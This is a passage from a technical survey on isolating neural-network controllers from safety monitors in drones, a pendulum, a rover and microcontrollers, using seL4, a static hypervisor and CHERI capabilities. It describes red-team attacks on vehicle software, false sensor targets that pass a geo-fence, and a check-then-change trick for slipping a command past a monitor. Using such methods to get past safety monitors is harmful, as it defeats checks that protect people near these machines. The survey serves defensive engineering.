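From there, the attackers could not escape into other components. The worst they could do was send false data to the mission software through the permitted channel. Fisher reports that the attackers could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any assessment after the first, and Cofer and colleagues report that the attackers found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts. The red team may have missed a flaw, but it had more access than most real attackers would.

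A learned perception component, such as an object detector, could take the camera software's place in the Linux virtual machine. It would run there with its inference runtime and send only its results to the mission software. If a malformed image triggered an overflow in the runtime and gave an attacker control, the attacker would have roughly the access the red team started with. However, HACMS did not test a neural network in this position, and a network that uses an accelerator would add a device with its own access to memory.

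On the programme's quadcopter, the camera software drew a box around each object of a chosen colour. The channel from Linux to the rest of the system could carry only the coordinates of these boxes.

In an April 2017 demonstration, attackers entered the quadcopter's Linux system over Wi-Fi. On a version with a security hole, they reached memory outside the virtual machine and replaced the cryptographic keys. The real ground station lost contact, and the attackers landed the aircraft where they wanted. On the secure version, they found only blank memory where the keys had been. They then ran a program that kept copying itself until Linux crashed. The camera stopped working, but the operator kept control of the quadcopter and restarted the virtual machine within seconds.

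So isolation preserved control of the aircraft but could not keep the camera software running. A drone that needs a neural network to see obstacles would need a fallback, such as hovering in place, for the seconds when that software is down.

### Two attacks in flight

The Little Bird's final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017 in Mesa, Arizona, and included two attacks.

In the first attack, the red team plugged a tiny computer into the data recorder's USB socket. The device acted as a keyboard and entered commands to install a virus. On the original software, the virus spread from the recorder and repeatedly ordered the camera to fold away, which ended the mission. On seL4, the virus stayed in the recorder's virtual machine and could not affect the camera or the flight.

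The second attack used a flight mode in which the helicopter circles the point where the camera is aimed. Boeing changed the camera software to report a false point on a mountain outside the permitted area. The kernel would not block this report, because the camera software was allowed to send such coordinates and they were correctly formed.

A geo-fence, newly added to the mission software, stopped the attack. It compared the helicopter's position and speed with a rectangular boundary. When the helicopter was about to cross the boundary, the geo-fence commanded it to loiter inside.

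In Simplex terms, the geo-fence was the safety monitor and loitering was the fallback. Both depended on seL4, because on the original software an attacker who controlled the camera code might have switched the geo-fence off. Isolation kept the monitor intact, but the monitor caught the false coordinates because it checked the helicopter's own position, which the camera software could not falsify. If the false point had been inside the geo-fence, the helicopter would have circled it.

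Heiser reports that DARPA later invited visitors to the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to take over a drone protected by seL4, and that nobody succeeded.

### RapidEdge: autonomy software in a virtual machine

A more recent project moved from camera software to the software that decides what an aircraft does. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) presented a test of RapidEdge, software from the aerospace company Collins that lets several unmanned aircraft carry out a mission together. An operator sets a goal, and the software works out the actions and sends each aircraft commands for airspeed, bank angle and vertical speed.

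Collins ran RapidEdge unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4, using a real processor board with simulated aircraft and sensors. In a surveillance mission with several aircraft, the software behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration. The test showed that existing autonomy software can work on seL4, but it did not include an attack.

RapidEdge needs several cores to perform well, but seL4 lacked multicore support, so Collins ran one virtual machine on seL4 and left two other RapidEdge applications in the simulation. The plan is to move them onto seL4 when it can use more cores.

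The layout resembles the first stage of the Little Bird's rebuild. Mission planning, autonomous behaviours and collision avoidance all share one virtual machine. seL4 can stop a fault in the planner from reaching software outside the virtual machine, but not from reaching the collision avoidance inside it. If a developer added a neural planner, the collision avoidance would need its own partition to serve as a safety monitor. Collins plans to add a firewall and a behaviour monitor outside the virtual machine.

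### Adding a monitor for well-formed commands

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, start from the same weakness that the false camera coordinates exploit. Their attacker has taken over a drone's ground station and can send valid, authenticated commands, such as one to open the parachute while the drone is climbing. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, documents conditions for opening a parachute, but earlier researchers found that it did not enforce them.

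A monitor can reject such commands. The researchers used DATUM, a tool that checks each message against rules about its values, its order and the state of the drone. But an attacker who also controls the drone's network software could bypass the monitor, so the researchers combined DATUM with seL4. One virtual machine receives network traffic and writes the decoded commands to shared memory. A second contains DATUM and the autopilot, and every command must pass DATUM's checks before it reaches the autopilot.

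One of the attacks shows that a useful rule has to consider several settings together instead of only checking that each is within its range. PX4 limits how fast a drone may pitch to 220 degrees per second by default, but it accepts any limit up to 1,800. With two other settings high, a limit of 221 was enough to cause a crash.

That rule is hard to write. Amorim and colleagues give a sample formula that multiplies three settings to get the highest safe pitch rate. One of the three is 0 by default, so the formula would reject every positive limit on a drone with default settings. They present the formula as an illustration with adjustable weights, but no choice of weights would fix this.

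The researchers sent DATUM the messages from three known attacks, and it detected all three. They also measured delay and memory use in simulation with both autopilots:

| Setup | ArduPilot delay | PX4 delay | ArduPilot memory | PX4 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

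The monitor adds only about 0.25 milliseconds. Most of PX4's extra delay comes with the isolation, and the researchers mainly blame the way their two virtual machines exchange data. Each side repeatedly checks the shared memory for new messages instead of waiting for a signal. The researchers expect that using seL4's own calls directly would be faster, but this would require changing Linux.

A delay of 6.9 milliseconds is acceptable for commands from the ground but would be too long for a neural controller's motor commands, because PX4's network produces a new set every 1.5 milliseconds. A monitor for the motor commands would have to run directly on seL4 and receive them as kernel messages.

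The monitor would also have to move if the autopilot contained a neural flight mode. DATUM shares a virtual machine with the autopilot, which makes sense when the threat comes from the network link, but it would then share that machine with the learned component too. An attacker who gained control of the inference runtime, and then of Linux, could switch DATUM off. Even without an attack, DATUM would not check the neural network's motor commands, because it checks only what arrives from outside.

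## A hypervisor between a neural controller and its monitor: the pendulum and the rover

A hypervisor can give a neural network a complete Linux system while keeping the safety monitor in a separate virtual machine on the same chip. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two such systems, one that balances a pendulum and one that drives a rover along a corridor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in 2026, describes both. In their tests, the monitors intervened when the pendulum or the rover got into danger. But nobody tried to break the memory isolation, so the tests are better evidence for the monitors than for the isolation.

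### How the hypervisor confines Linux

Both systems use CLARE, a commercial hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware. An engineer assigns processor cores, memory and devices to each virtual machine in advance, and CLARE enforces that division while the system runs. Cicero (2022), in *The Role of Virtualization at the Edge for Mixed-Criticality Applications*, put CLARE's size at about 8,000 lines of code. That is close to the size of seL4's kernel, but Nesti and colleagues do not offer a proof like seL4's.

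*Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) explains that a hypervisor on an Arm chip confines a virtual machine by adding a second address translation. Linux first translates a program's address into what it treats as a physical address. The processor then translates that result using tables that only the hypervisor can change.

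An attacker who takes over the inference runtime and then the Linux kernel can rewrite all of Linux's own page tables. But no entry in the hypervisor's tables for this virtual machine leads to the monitor's memory, so the attacker has no address that reaches it. The processor blocks any access that has no entry and alerts the hypervisor. Separate Linux processes would give weaker protection, because an attacker who controlled the kernel could reach them all.

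The hypervisor can block the network's direct access to the motors in the same way. If the hypervisor's tables leave out the motors' registers, the network's virtual machine has to send its commands to the monitor's side.

### Who owns the sensors and motors

The pendulum is a Furuta pendulum, a standard test for fast controllers. A motor swings a horizontal arm, and a rod turns freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the rod upright by moving the arm.

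Both systems use AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ chip, which has four Cortex-A53 cores and an area of programmable logic.

| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Network's virtual machine | Linux, 3 cores | Ubuntu Linux, 2 cores |
| Its devices | None in the control loop | Camera, internet connection |
| Monitor's virtual machine | Erika3, a real-time operating system, 1 core | Stripped-down Ubuntu Linux, 2 cores |
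| Its devices | Angle sensors, motor | Lidar (a laser distance sensor), motors |
| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |

The pendulum's control cycle works as follows:

1. The monitor's virtual machine measures the angles of the arm and the rod, works out how fast each is changing, and sends these four numbers to the network's virtual machine.
2. A Linux program, which constantly checks for new messages, runs the network and sends back one number, the motor command.
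3. The monitor's virtual machine also computes the fallback controller's command.
4. It applies whichever command the monitor has selected.

Each channel holds only the latest message, so neither side has to work through a backlog. The network is tiny, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 769 parameters in total. Nesti and colleagues trained it in simulation.

### The pendulum's safe region

The monitor must hand control to the fallback controller while the pendulum is in a state from which the fallback can still bring the rod back to balance. Nobody can calculate the set of these states exactly, so the researchers fitted an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions, inside an estimate of it.

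The monitor checks whether the pendulum is inside the ellipsoid by calculating x′Px. The vector x contains the four numbers that describe the pendulum's state, measured from the balanced position, and P is a 4 × 4 table of weights. The calculation multiplies each number in x by every number in x, including itself, multiplies each product by the matching weight, and adds up the 16 results. The total, which the researchers call an instability index, is 0 at the balanced position and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

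When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches from the network to the fallback controller. It returns control to the network only once the index has fallen below 0.1.

A simplified version with invented weights uses only the rod's tilt in degrees and its speed in degrees per second:

Index = (tilt ÷ 20)² + (speed ÷ 100)²

- Tilt 10, speed 50: 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The network stays in control.
- Tilt 10, speed 90: 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06. The fallback controller takes over.
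- Tilt 8, speed 40: 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The fallback controller keeps control.
- Tilt 4, speed 20: 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The network takes over again.

The index reflects how fast the rod is falling as well as its tilt, so it can distinguish the first two cases, which have the same tilt and which a limit on tilt alone would treat alike. The gap between 1 and 0.1 prevents the system from switching between the two controllers every few milliseconds near the edge. The researchers chose 0.1 by experiment.

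The ellipsoid depends on the pendulum and the fallback controller but not on the network. An engineer can therefore retrain the network, or replace it with a much larger one, without recalculating the safe region.

To test the switch, the researchers pushed the pendulum while the network was balancing it. The index rose, the monitor switched to the fallback controller, and the network resumed control once the rod was steady. This test did not involve a software fault.

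### Checking the present state instead of the next one

The pendulum's monitor checks only the pendulum's current position, whereas Jagtap and colleagues' helicopter monitor predicts where a command would take the helicopter before accepting it.

The difference matters near the edge of the ellipsoid. In the simplified example, a tilt of 10 degrees and a speed of 85 give an index of 0.97, so the monitor lets the network act. If the network then pushes hard the wrong way, one 4-millisecond cycle later the tilt might be 10.4 degrees and the speed 110, for an index of 1.48. The monitor switches to the fallback controller, but the pendulum is already outside the region where that controller is supposed to be able to save it.

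Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires a one-step prediction. They left it out because the timing was tight and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, which leaves a margin for a late switch. They report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments.

They also checked the ellipsoid by simulating states along its boundary while varying the model's physical parameters by 5%. The fallback controller recovered from every state they tested, though they note that such sampling cannot guarantee recovery absolutely. An engineer who copied this design for a machine with a stronger motor or a longer control period would have to recheck the margin, because a single bad command could carry that machine further.

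### A longest time of 3,975.657 microseconds

The pendulum's monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and has the highest priority in its virtual machine. The control task, which reads the sensors and drives the motor, runs every 4 milliseconds. Two less urgent tasks run every 10 and 20 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues measured the main steps over 10,000 samples:

| Step | Shortest (µs) | Longest (µs) |
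|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.789 | 2.387 |
| Sending the state to the network | 1.697 | 3.693 |
| Reading the network's command | 1.694 | 3.179 |
| Calculating the index | 0.174 | 0.382 |
| Switching logic | 0.113 | 3.124 |
| Full trip through Linux and the network | 288.579 | 3,975.657 |

As the researchers point out, the longest full trip they observed is shorter than the 4,000-microsecond period. The margin is 24 microseconds, or 0.6%, and the true worst case could be longer than the observed maximum.

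At 250 cycles a second and one sample per cycle, 10,000 samples cover 40 seconds of operation. Suppose a rare combination of events in Linux makes one trip in 50,000 too slow. The chance that 10,000 samples include no such delay is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%, even though the delay would occur every 200 seconds on average.

The result also depends on what else the chip was doing. *SPHERE* (Biondi, Casini and colleagues, 2021) tested a different hypervisor on the same family of chips. Under heavy memory load, the longest response to an interrupt became 7 to 15 times as long. A guaranteed bound would require analyzing every path through the software and the worst delays the hardware can add, which is hardly practical for Linux. CLARE can reduce such delays by dividing the cache between virtual machines and limiting their memory traffic.

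Part of the 3,976 microseconds may be waiting time. Cittadini, Marinoni and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting AI-powered real-time cyber-physical systems on heterogeneous platforms via hypervisor technology*, measured how long messages took to travel from Linux to the safety side of a CLARE-based drone. The channel took less than a microsecond, but the receiving task ran only every 10 milliseconds, so some messages waited up to 9.5 milliseconds. If the pendulum's figure includes a similar wait, a value just under the period is less concerning.

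The pendulum's safety does not depend on Linux running on time, because the monitor also checks whether the network's latest message is fresh and can switch to the fallback controller if Linux has missed a deadline. Only the software on the monitor's side has to run on time. The longest times measured for the first five steps in the table add up to about 12.8 microseconds, or 0.6% of the monitor's 2-millisecond period. The true worst case could be longer, but the total would have to grow more than a hundredfold to cause a missed deadline.

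### The rover's speed zones

The rover has to drive about 20 metres through a corridor with two turns and stop at a QR code. The monitor's virtual machine reduces the lidar's measurements to three distances: ahead, 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right. The network receives these distances and returns a speed and a turning rate. The camera only reads the QR code.

No simple equation describes everything a rover might run into, so Nesti and colleagues used distance limits instead of an ellipsoid. The monitor applies one of four rules, depending on how close the nearest obstacle is:

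- **Far away:** the network's command goes to the motors unchanged.
- **Zone 1:** the speed may not exceed 1.5 metres per second.
- **Zone 2:** the speed may not exceed 1 metre per second.
- **Zone 3:** the rover stops, and a person has to confirm before the network can drive again.

The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They then had the rover drive towards a wall or obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the zones slowed and stopped it in time.

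In another test, they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. At 1 metre per second, the rover covers up to 10 centimetres in that time, and then it still has to brake.

The network cannot normally command a speed above 1 metre per second, so the limits in zones 1 and 2 do not affect it. In ordinary driving, the rover depends on the stop in zone 3.

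### One-way buffers

The rover's two virtual machines exchange data through two buffers in shared memory. The network receives the distances through one buffer, which the hypervisor lets the network's virtual machine read but not write. It sends its commands back through the other, with the permissions reversed.

If both sides could write to a single buffer, an overflow in the inference runtime might replace a distance of 0.3 metres with 30. A monitor that later read the distance from that buffer would treat the corridor as clear. With one-way buffers, the processor blocks the write, so the learned component can corrupt only its own commands.

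The buffers are also fast. In 10,000 trials, more than 99% of 64-byte messages made the round trip within 10 microseconds, which is 0.01% of the rover's control period and 0.25% of the pendulum's. This is partly because, as Cittadini and colleagues explain, the software on each side uses the shared memory directly, without calling the hypervisor for every message.

### Why the monitor should copy a command before checking it

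As with a shared frame on seL4, the network's virtual machine can change a command after the monitor has checked it. Suppose the rover is in zone 2, where the limit is 1 metre per second:

1. The network's virtual machine writes a speed of 0.8 to the buffer.
2. The monitor reads 0.8 and accepts it.
3. The network's virtual machine changes the speed to 3.0.
4. The monitor's software reads the buffer again to send the command to the motors, and sends 3.0.

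The hypervisor does not block the change, because the network's virtual machine is allowed to write to this buffer at any time. An accidental change at the wrong moment is unlikely, but an attacker could keep switching the value from another core and would get 10 chances a second, or 36,000 an hour.

The remedy, as on seL4, is for the monitor to copy the command first, then check and send only the copy. The command might still change during copying, so that the copy combines an old speed with a new turning rate, but this is safe as long as the monitor checks the combination it sends. The programmer also has to make sure the compiler doesn't remove the copy as unnecessary, which would make the monitor read the shared memory twice.

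*Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a literature review, lists checksums among the ways to protect data when critical and less critical software share a computer. Checksums can reveal accidental damage, but they would not solve the problem, because an attacker who controls the sender can calculate a valid checksum for a harmful command.

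CLARE's buffers also store the positions of the next write and the next read. If the network's virtual machine can change a position that the monitor's software uses, that software should check that the position lies inside the buffer before using it. Otherwise, a false position could make the software read unrelated memory as a command.

### An attack that left the memory barrier alone

Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack on the rover. They had built the network's software to accept a multiplier from outside, and during the test they set it to 2, which let the network request up to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved from side to side and the monitor slowed it several times, but the rover reached the QR code without a safety stop.

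The researchers concede that this "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The doubled commands arrived through the ordinary buffer, and nothing tried to write to the monitor's memory. A rover with the network and the monitor in one address space would probably have passed the same test. On the Little Bird, the red team had full control of a Linux virtual machine and tried to get out of it. A similar test of CLARE would give attackers control of the network's Linux system and ask them to change one of the monitor's speed limits.

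The rover's side zones also rely on the network more than they should. The researchers kept them small because the corridor is only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They argue that small zones are enough because the network's last layer limits the rover's speed to 1 metre per second. But that layer is part of the component they treat as untrustworthy, and an attacker who controls the virtual machine can bypass it, as their own multiplier did. The test at 3 metres per second covered only obstacles ahead of the rover.

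Cittadini and colleagues' drone experiment comes closer to testing isolation. The drone's Linux side sent the safety side a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show it was still working. The researchers injected a fault into Linux while the drone was turning to follow a target. The safety side detected the missing heartbeats, and about 10 milliseconds later its backup controller held the drone's heading. Without the backup, the drone would have kept spinning. The safety side thus kept working after Linux failed, although an attacker in control of Linux could have kept sending heartbeats.

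That drone ran its object detector on an accelerator in the chip's programmable logic. The pendulum's and the rover's networks were small enough to run on the ordinary cores, so the newer experiments did not test isolation from an accelerator.

Three of the seven researchers behind the pendulum and rover experiments disclose financial ties to Accelerat, the company that sells CLARE. These ties do not invalidate the measurements, but a failed attack by outsiders would be more convincing evidence that the isolation works.

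### Harmful commands that break no rule

Isolation cannot stop a harmful command that the monitor's rules allow, as with a false camera target inside the Little Bird's geo-fence. If the corridor ended in downward stairs, the lidar might detect no obstacle ahead. The monitor would then pass on the network's command, and the rover would drive over the edge even though its memory had not been corrupted.

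A faulty sensor could cause a similar failure. The network and the monitor use distances from the same lidar, so if it reported a nearby wall as far away, both would be wrong. Nesti and colleagues recorded no such error but recommend adding a separate check for sensor faults.

The rover's monitor shares its virtual machine with a Linux kernel, the robotics framework ROS 2 and the manufacturers' ready-made software for the lidar and motors. The hypervisor does not protect the monitor from faults in any of these. The pendulum's monitor shares its virtual machine with much less software.

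### The engineering cost

The hypervisor itself takes little processor time. Cittadini and colleagues ran their object detector on three cores with and without CLARE and found almost no difference in speed. Reserving the fourth core for the safety side slowed the detector somewhat more. It processed 27.5 images a second on three cores with CLARE and 29.6 on all four cores without it, so the separation reduced its speed by about 7%. The reduction may be larger with a faster camera, because this one supplied only about 30 images a second and limited the four-core setup.

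Nesti and colleagues found the design work harder because engineers need to know how to configure a hypervisor and two operating systems have to share one chip's resources. The pendulum caused little trouble because its safety software fitted on one core and the network needed none of the hardware in the control loop, though reading the angle sensors required custom logic.

On the rover, both virtual machines needed Ethernet and USB ports, so the researchers had to split the ports between the machines, which complicated testing and debugging. The safety side needed two cores to run Linux and ROS 2, and finding a workable division of the hardware took several attempts. Using ROS 2 meant the researchers didn't have to write their own sensor and motor software, but it sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Getting messages to pass reliably and quickly between ROS 2 and the shared buffers also took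 several attempts. The researchers have not yet measured how much extra power the design uses, which would matter for a battery-powered robot.

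## CHERIoT and CheriFreeRTOS: isolation by hardware capabilities

CHERI, a set of processor extensions, attaches limits on memory access to each pointer, a value that refers to a place in memory. This lets a learned component and a safety monitor share one address space and one privilege level without being able to overwrite each other's memory. Its limits are finer than those of a hypervisor, which confines a whole Linux system, or a memory protection unit (MPU), which confines a process to a few regions. The University of Cambridge and SRI International began developing CHERI in 2010 (Faily, 2025, *Biting the CHERI bullet*).

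Two operating systems use CHERI to isolate components on embedded processors. CheriFreeRTOS is a research version of FreeRTOS, and CHERIoT RTOS runs on a new kind of microcontroller whose first chips arrived in 2026. The papers that introduced them report tests on network software and a car controller, but not on neural networks.

### What a capability contains

CHERI replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. seL4 has capabilities too, but its kernel stores and checks them, whereas a CHERI processor checks one at every memory access. Amar, Chisnall and colleagues (2023), in *CHERIoT*, describe a compact format for 32-bit microcontrollers:

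| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 32 bits | Where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | 22 bits | The start and end of the memory it may access, in compressed form |
| Permissions | 6 bits | Whether it allows reading, writing, executing and so on |
| Object type | 3 bits | Whether the capability is sealed, meaning locked until authorised code unlocks it |
| Validity tag | 1 bit, stored separately | Whether the capability is genuine |

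The validity tag prevents forgery because programs cannot write to it directly. If a program writes ordinary data over part of a capability in memory, the processor clears the tag, leaving only a number. An attacker who knows the exact address of the monitor's tilt limit therefore cannot access the limit with the address alone.

When the chip starts, its registers hold root capabilities that together grant access to everything. The start-up software derives narrower capabilities from the roots, hands them out and erases the roots. From then on, a program can shrink a capability's bounds or remove permissions, but no instruction widens the bounds, restores a permission or sets a cleared tag. CHERIoT has no capability that allows both writing and executing, so an attacker who fills the tensor arena with machine code cannot run it through the pointer used to write it.

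### One byte past the tensor arena

Suppose the inference runtime holds a capability for the 50 KB tensor arena from the Tock example, and the monitor's tilt limit comes directly after it. The addresses are invented:

- Lower bound: 128,000.
- Upper bound: 128,000 + 51,200 = 179,200.
- Last byte the runtime may write: 179,199.
- Address of the monitor's tilt limit: 179,200.

An arithmetic routine runs one step too far and tries to write a byte to address 179,200. The processor compares the address with the capability's upper bound and raises a fault before writing the byte. The tilt limit keeps its value, even though the runtime and the monitor share an address space and run at the same privilege level.

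The older MPU left 6 KB of memory accessible past the end of this arena, and seL4's pages left 2 KB. The capability leaves none, provided the arena starts at a suitable address. CHERIoT can exactly represent the bounds of any object up to 511 bytes, but the bounds of a larger object must be multiples of a power of two that grows with the object's size. For this 51,200-byte arena, that power of two is 128, and the arena's bounds, 128,000 and 179,200, are both multiples of it.

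Software has to set the bounds in the right place. In the earlier example of a wrapped size calculation, the runtime reserved 4 bytes for 65 values. If the allocator had returned a capability for exactly those 4 bytes, the second value would have caused a fault. But a runtime that uses a tensor arena receives the arena as one large block and divides it up itself. Unless its memory planner also narrows the capability for each tensor, an overflow from one tensor into the next stays within bounds, and the network computes wrong commands without causing a fault.

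### CompartOS: a compartment for each library

Bounds on pointers catch many errors, but an attacker who controls the runtime can use every capability the runtime can reach. If the monitor is part of the same program, these may include capabilities for the monitor's data. Isolating the monitor therefore requires dividing the program into compartments that start with different capabilities.

Almatary, Dodson and colleagues (2022), in *CompartOS*, proposed a way of doing this for large existing programs whose owners cannot afford to rewrite them. Their compartments follow divisions that the code already has. Each one is a library or a single compiled source file. CheriFreeRTOS, their implementation, works as follows:

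1. The developer compiles each library as a separate module and may specify which modules can call which.
2. At start-up, a trusted loader gives each module a table of capabilities for its own functions and variables.
3. For each permitted call into another module, the loader adds a short piece of code called a trampoline.
4. When a module makes the call, the trampoline saves the caller's state, switches to the other module's table and jumps to the requested function. Afterwards it restores the caller's table.

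If the inference runtime and the monitor were separate modules, the runtime's table would contain no capability that gives access to the monitor's variables. The processor doesn't change privilege level during a call between modules, and no kernel has to reload a list of memory regions. However, the design needs at least a few megabytes of memory, and the microcontroller on PX4's board has only one megabyte.

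### Recovery in a car controller

Catching an overflow is of limited use if the device then stops. The original FreeRTOS code for this RISC-V processor hung or reset when the processor raised an exception. In CheriFreeRTOS, each compartment can have its own fault handler, which determines what happens after a fault.

Almatary and colleagues tried this on an existing demonstration of a car's electronic control unit. The unit's code for J1939, a protocol for messages between vehicle components, contained a buffer overflow through which an attacker could stop the unit from reading the brake pedal. The main loop runs every 50 milliseconds, so recovery has to take less time than that. They measured several responses, including one for a similar flaw in the unit's internet software:

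| Response | Time | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the message and return an error | 30 µs | Some memory stays occupied after each attack |
| Drop the message and free the memory | 60 µs | Needs code written for this compartment |
| Reset the compartment's variables | 83 µs | Suits a compartment that keeps no lasting state |
| Restart the internet software | 1 s | Other compartments have to reconnect |
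| Restart the whole system | At least 2 s | Stops steering and braking commands |

The critical compartments kept meeting their deadlines during the one-second restart. The researchers also tested a compartment that was malicious throughout. CheriFreeRTOS disabled it within 22 microseconds of detecting a violation, by invalidating the capability for its table. But detecting the first violation took 14.4 milliseconds from the attempt, a delay the researchers admit could disturb the main loop.

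### The comparison with MPU designs

To compare CHERI with an MPU, Almatary and colleagues built versions of FreeRTOS that used RISC-V's physical memory protection (PMP), the equivalent of an MPU. They ran all versions on a reprogrammable chip (FPGA) and uploaded an 8-megabyte file to each. With every library in its own compartment, CheriFreeRTOS had 18% less bandwidth than the unprotected system (the paper's abstract gives 15%), and the PMP version had 60% less. Most of CheriFreeRTOS's slowdown came from using capabilities, and the compartments added less than 2%.

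The advantage of capabilities over PMP depends on how many boundaries the software crosses. A call between library compartments was 85% faster than in the matching PMP version, while a message from one task to another was 26.6% faster. A drone with two isolated tasks, one for the learned component and one for the monitor, would therefore gain less than the file server, which had more than nine library compartments. The researchers wrote the PMP versions themselves, modelled on existing systems, so the figures compare mechanisms, not finished products.

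Researchers judged that CHERI would have caught at least 10 of 13 published FreeRTOS vulnerabilities. They based this mostly on reading the vulnerability reports, but they also reproduced one severe flaw in the networking software and wrote a working attack for it.

### CHERIoT's switcher and sealed entry points

CHERIoT applies the same idea to chips with tens or hundreds of kilobytes of memory. Microsoft originally developed it, and several companies now maintain it. The chips have no MPU or memory management unit (MMU), so they rely on capabilities alone for isolation. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the operating system.

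A CHERIoT compartment contains code and global variables, and developers fix the set of compartments when they build the firmware. A thread has its own stack and moves between compartments by calling functions. At start-up, a compartment's only capabilities for anything outside it are in its import table.

If the learned component calls a function in the monitor's compartment, the call goes through a small trusted routine called the switcher:

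1. The learned component passes the switcher a sealed capability from its import table. This identifies the function, but the learned component cannot use it to read or change the monitor's memory.
2. The switcher, which alone can unseal it, records where to return on a stack that no compartment can access.
3. It clears the registers except for the arguments and gives the monitor's function an erased part of the thread's stack.
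4. The function runs with access to the monitor's code and data. When it finishes, the switcher clears up again and restores the learned component's capabilities.

Sealing forces every call to begin at a declared entry point. This prevents jumps into the middle of a function, which let attackers gain privilege in older versions of FreeRTOS.

The switcher has about 355 machine instructions. The rest of the trusted software is a loader, a memory allocator and a scheduler, with a total of about 6,600 lines of code. The loader can access everything, but the system erases it after start-up, and no remaining component can reach all of memory. A faulty scheduler could therefore stop the monitor from running but could not change its tilt limit. A faulty allocator could damage only data on the heap. A faulty switcher would be more dangerous because it can access every thread's registers and stack.

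### A network and its monitor in one firmware image

An engineer could put the inference runtime in one compartment, the monitor and fallback controller in a second, and the motor driver in a third, although no one has reported building such a system. Only the monitor's compartment would import the function that sets the motor speeds, so the inference runtime would have no capability for it. On PX4 and Tock, the engineer would have to build this restriction into other software.

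The engineer can verify this before the device ships. CHERIoT's linker produces a report that lists each compartment's imports, and an auditing tool compares the report with written rules. One rule might require that exactly one compartment can call the motor driver, and another that only the driver can access the motor's registers. The tool does not need the source code, which helps if a supplier delivers the inference runtime only in compiled form. If an update to the runtime began to use the radio, the new import would appear in the report.

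The learned component should run on its own thread. A compartment call runs on the caller's thread, so if the monitor called the runtime directly and the runtime entered an endless loop, the monitor would wait forever. If the monitor has a separate, higher-priority thread, a timer interrupt can pause the loop and let the monitor run. A function in an ordinary compartment can run with interrupts off only if its developer marked it that way, and the audit can find such functions.

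The audit is less helpful for checking what compartments pass to each other while the device runs. Suppose the monitor shares a record that contains sensor readings and a pointer to the monitor's limits. Removing write permission from the record's capability keeps the learned component from changing the record, but the component could still load the pointer and write to the limits through it. CHERIoT has another permission that can be removed to make everything reachable through the record read-only as well. If the developer forgets to remove it, the processor will allow the learned component to write to the limits because the component holds a valid capability for them.

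A data leak can also be more serious than on other chips, because the leaked data might include a writable capability. To reduce this risk, Amar and colleagues have the switcher clear registers and stacks between calls and have the allocator erase memory.

The monitor should copy the four motor commands out of the shared buffer before it checks them, as on seL4 and under a hypervisor. The learned component might free the buffer while the monitor is reading it, which would make the monitor fault. CHERIoT lets the monitor delay the release by placing a temporary claim on the buffer, which takes about 182 processor cycles.

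### Does CHERI protect freed memory?

Bounds do not protect against a pointer that a program keeps after freeing the memory it points to. Suppose the runtime frees an image buffer, and the allocator gives the same memory to the monitor for its predicted flight path. If the runtime still has its old capability, the address is within bounds and the tag is valid, so a late write through that capability would change the monitor's prediction. A monitor that keeps all its data in fixed variables avoids this problem because that memory is never freed.

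Faily writes that CHERI does not prevent such errors and that there are no plans to add this protection. That is correct for the basic CHERI instruction set, as Amar and colleagues confirmed in 2023, but some systems built on CHERI do offer protection. Faily's study used Morello, an experimental Arm board, and left CHERIoT hardware out. The following table is based on the 2025 comparison by Amar and colleagues:

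| System | Protection of freed heap memory |
|---|---|
| CHERI instruction set alone | None |
| CompartOS | None |
| CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system | For applications only, with the help of an MMU |
| CheriOS, a research system for larger computers | Yes, with the help of an MMU |
| CHERIoT | Yes, without an MMU |

CHERIoT keeps one bit for every 8 bytes of heap, which adds about 1.6% to the memory the heap needs. When a program frees a buffer, the allocator sets the bits for that buffer. Whenever the processor later loads a capability from memory, it looks up the bit for the capability's lower bound and clears the capability's validity tag if the bit is set. This check is reliable because a program can only narrow a capability, so the lower bound always lies inside the original buffer.

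On CHERIoT, the old capability thus becomes useless as soon as the buffer is freed, whereas CheriBSD removes old capabilities in batches and a program can still use them until the next batch. CHERIoT must still clear the remaining copies from memory before the allocator can reuse the buffer. A hardware unit called the revoker scans memory for them while the processor does other work, and takes about 1.5 milliseconds to scan one megabyte at 250 MHz.

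An allocation may have to wait for a scan to finish. Amar and colleagues advise against allocating memory in code with strict deadlines, so the monitor should reserve the memory it needs before take-off.

### Restarting a failed compartment

When a compartment faults, the switcher calls its error handler. If there is none, the switcher ends the call and returns to the compartment that made it, which takes 109 cycles. That is enough for a function that keeps no data between calls. An inference runtime might have left its tensor arena half updated, and its handler could then restart the compartment:

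1. Block new calls into the compartment.
2. Force out any other threads that are still inside.
3. Free all the heap memory that the compartment allocated.
4. Reset its global variables to their starting values.

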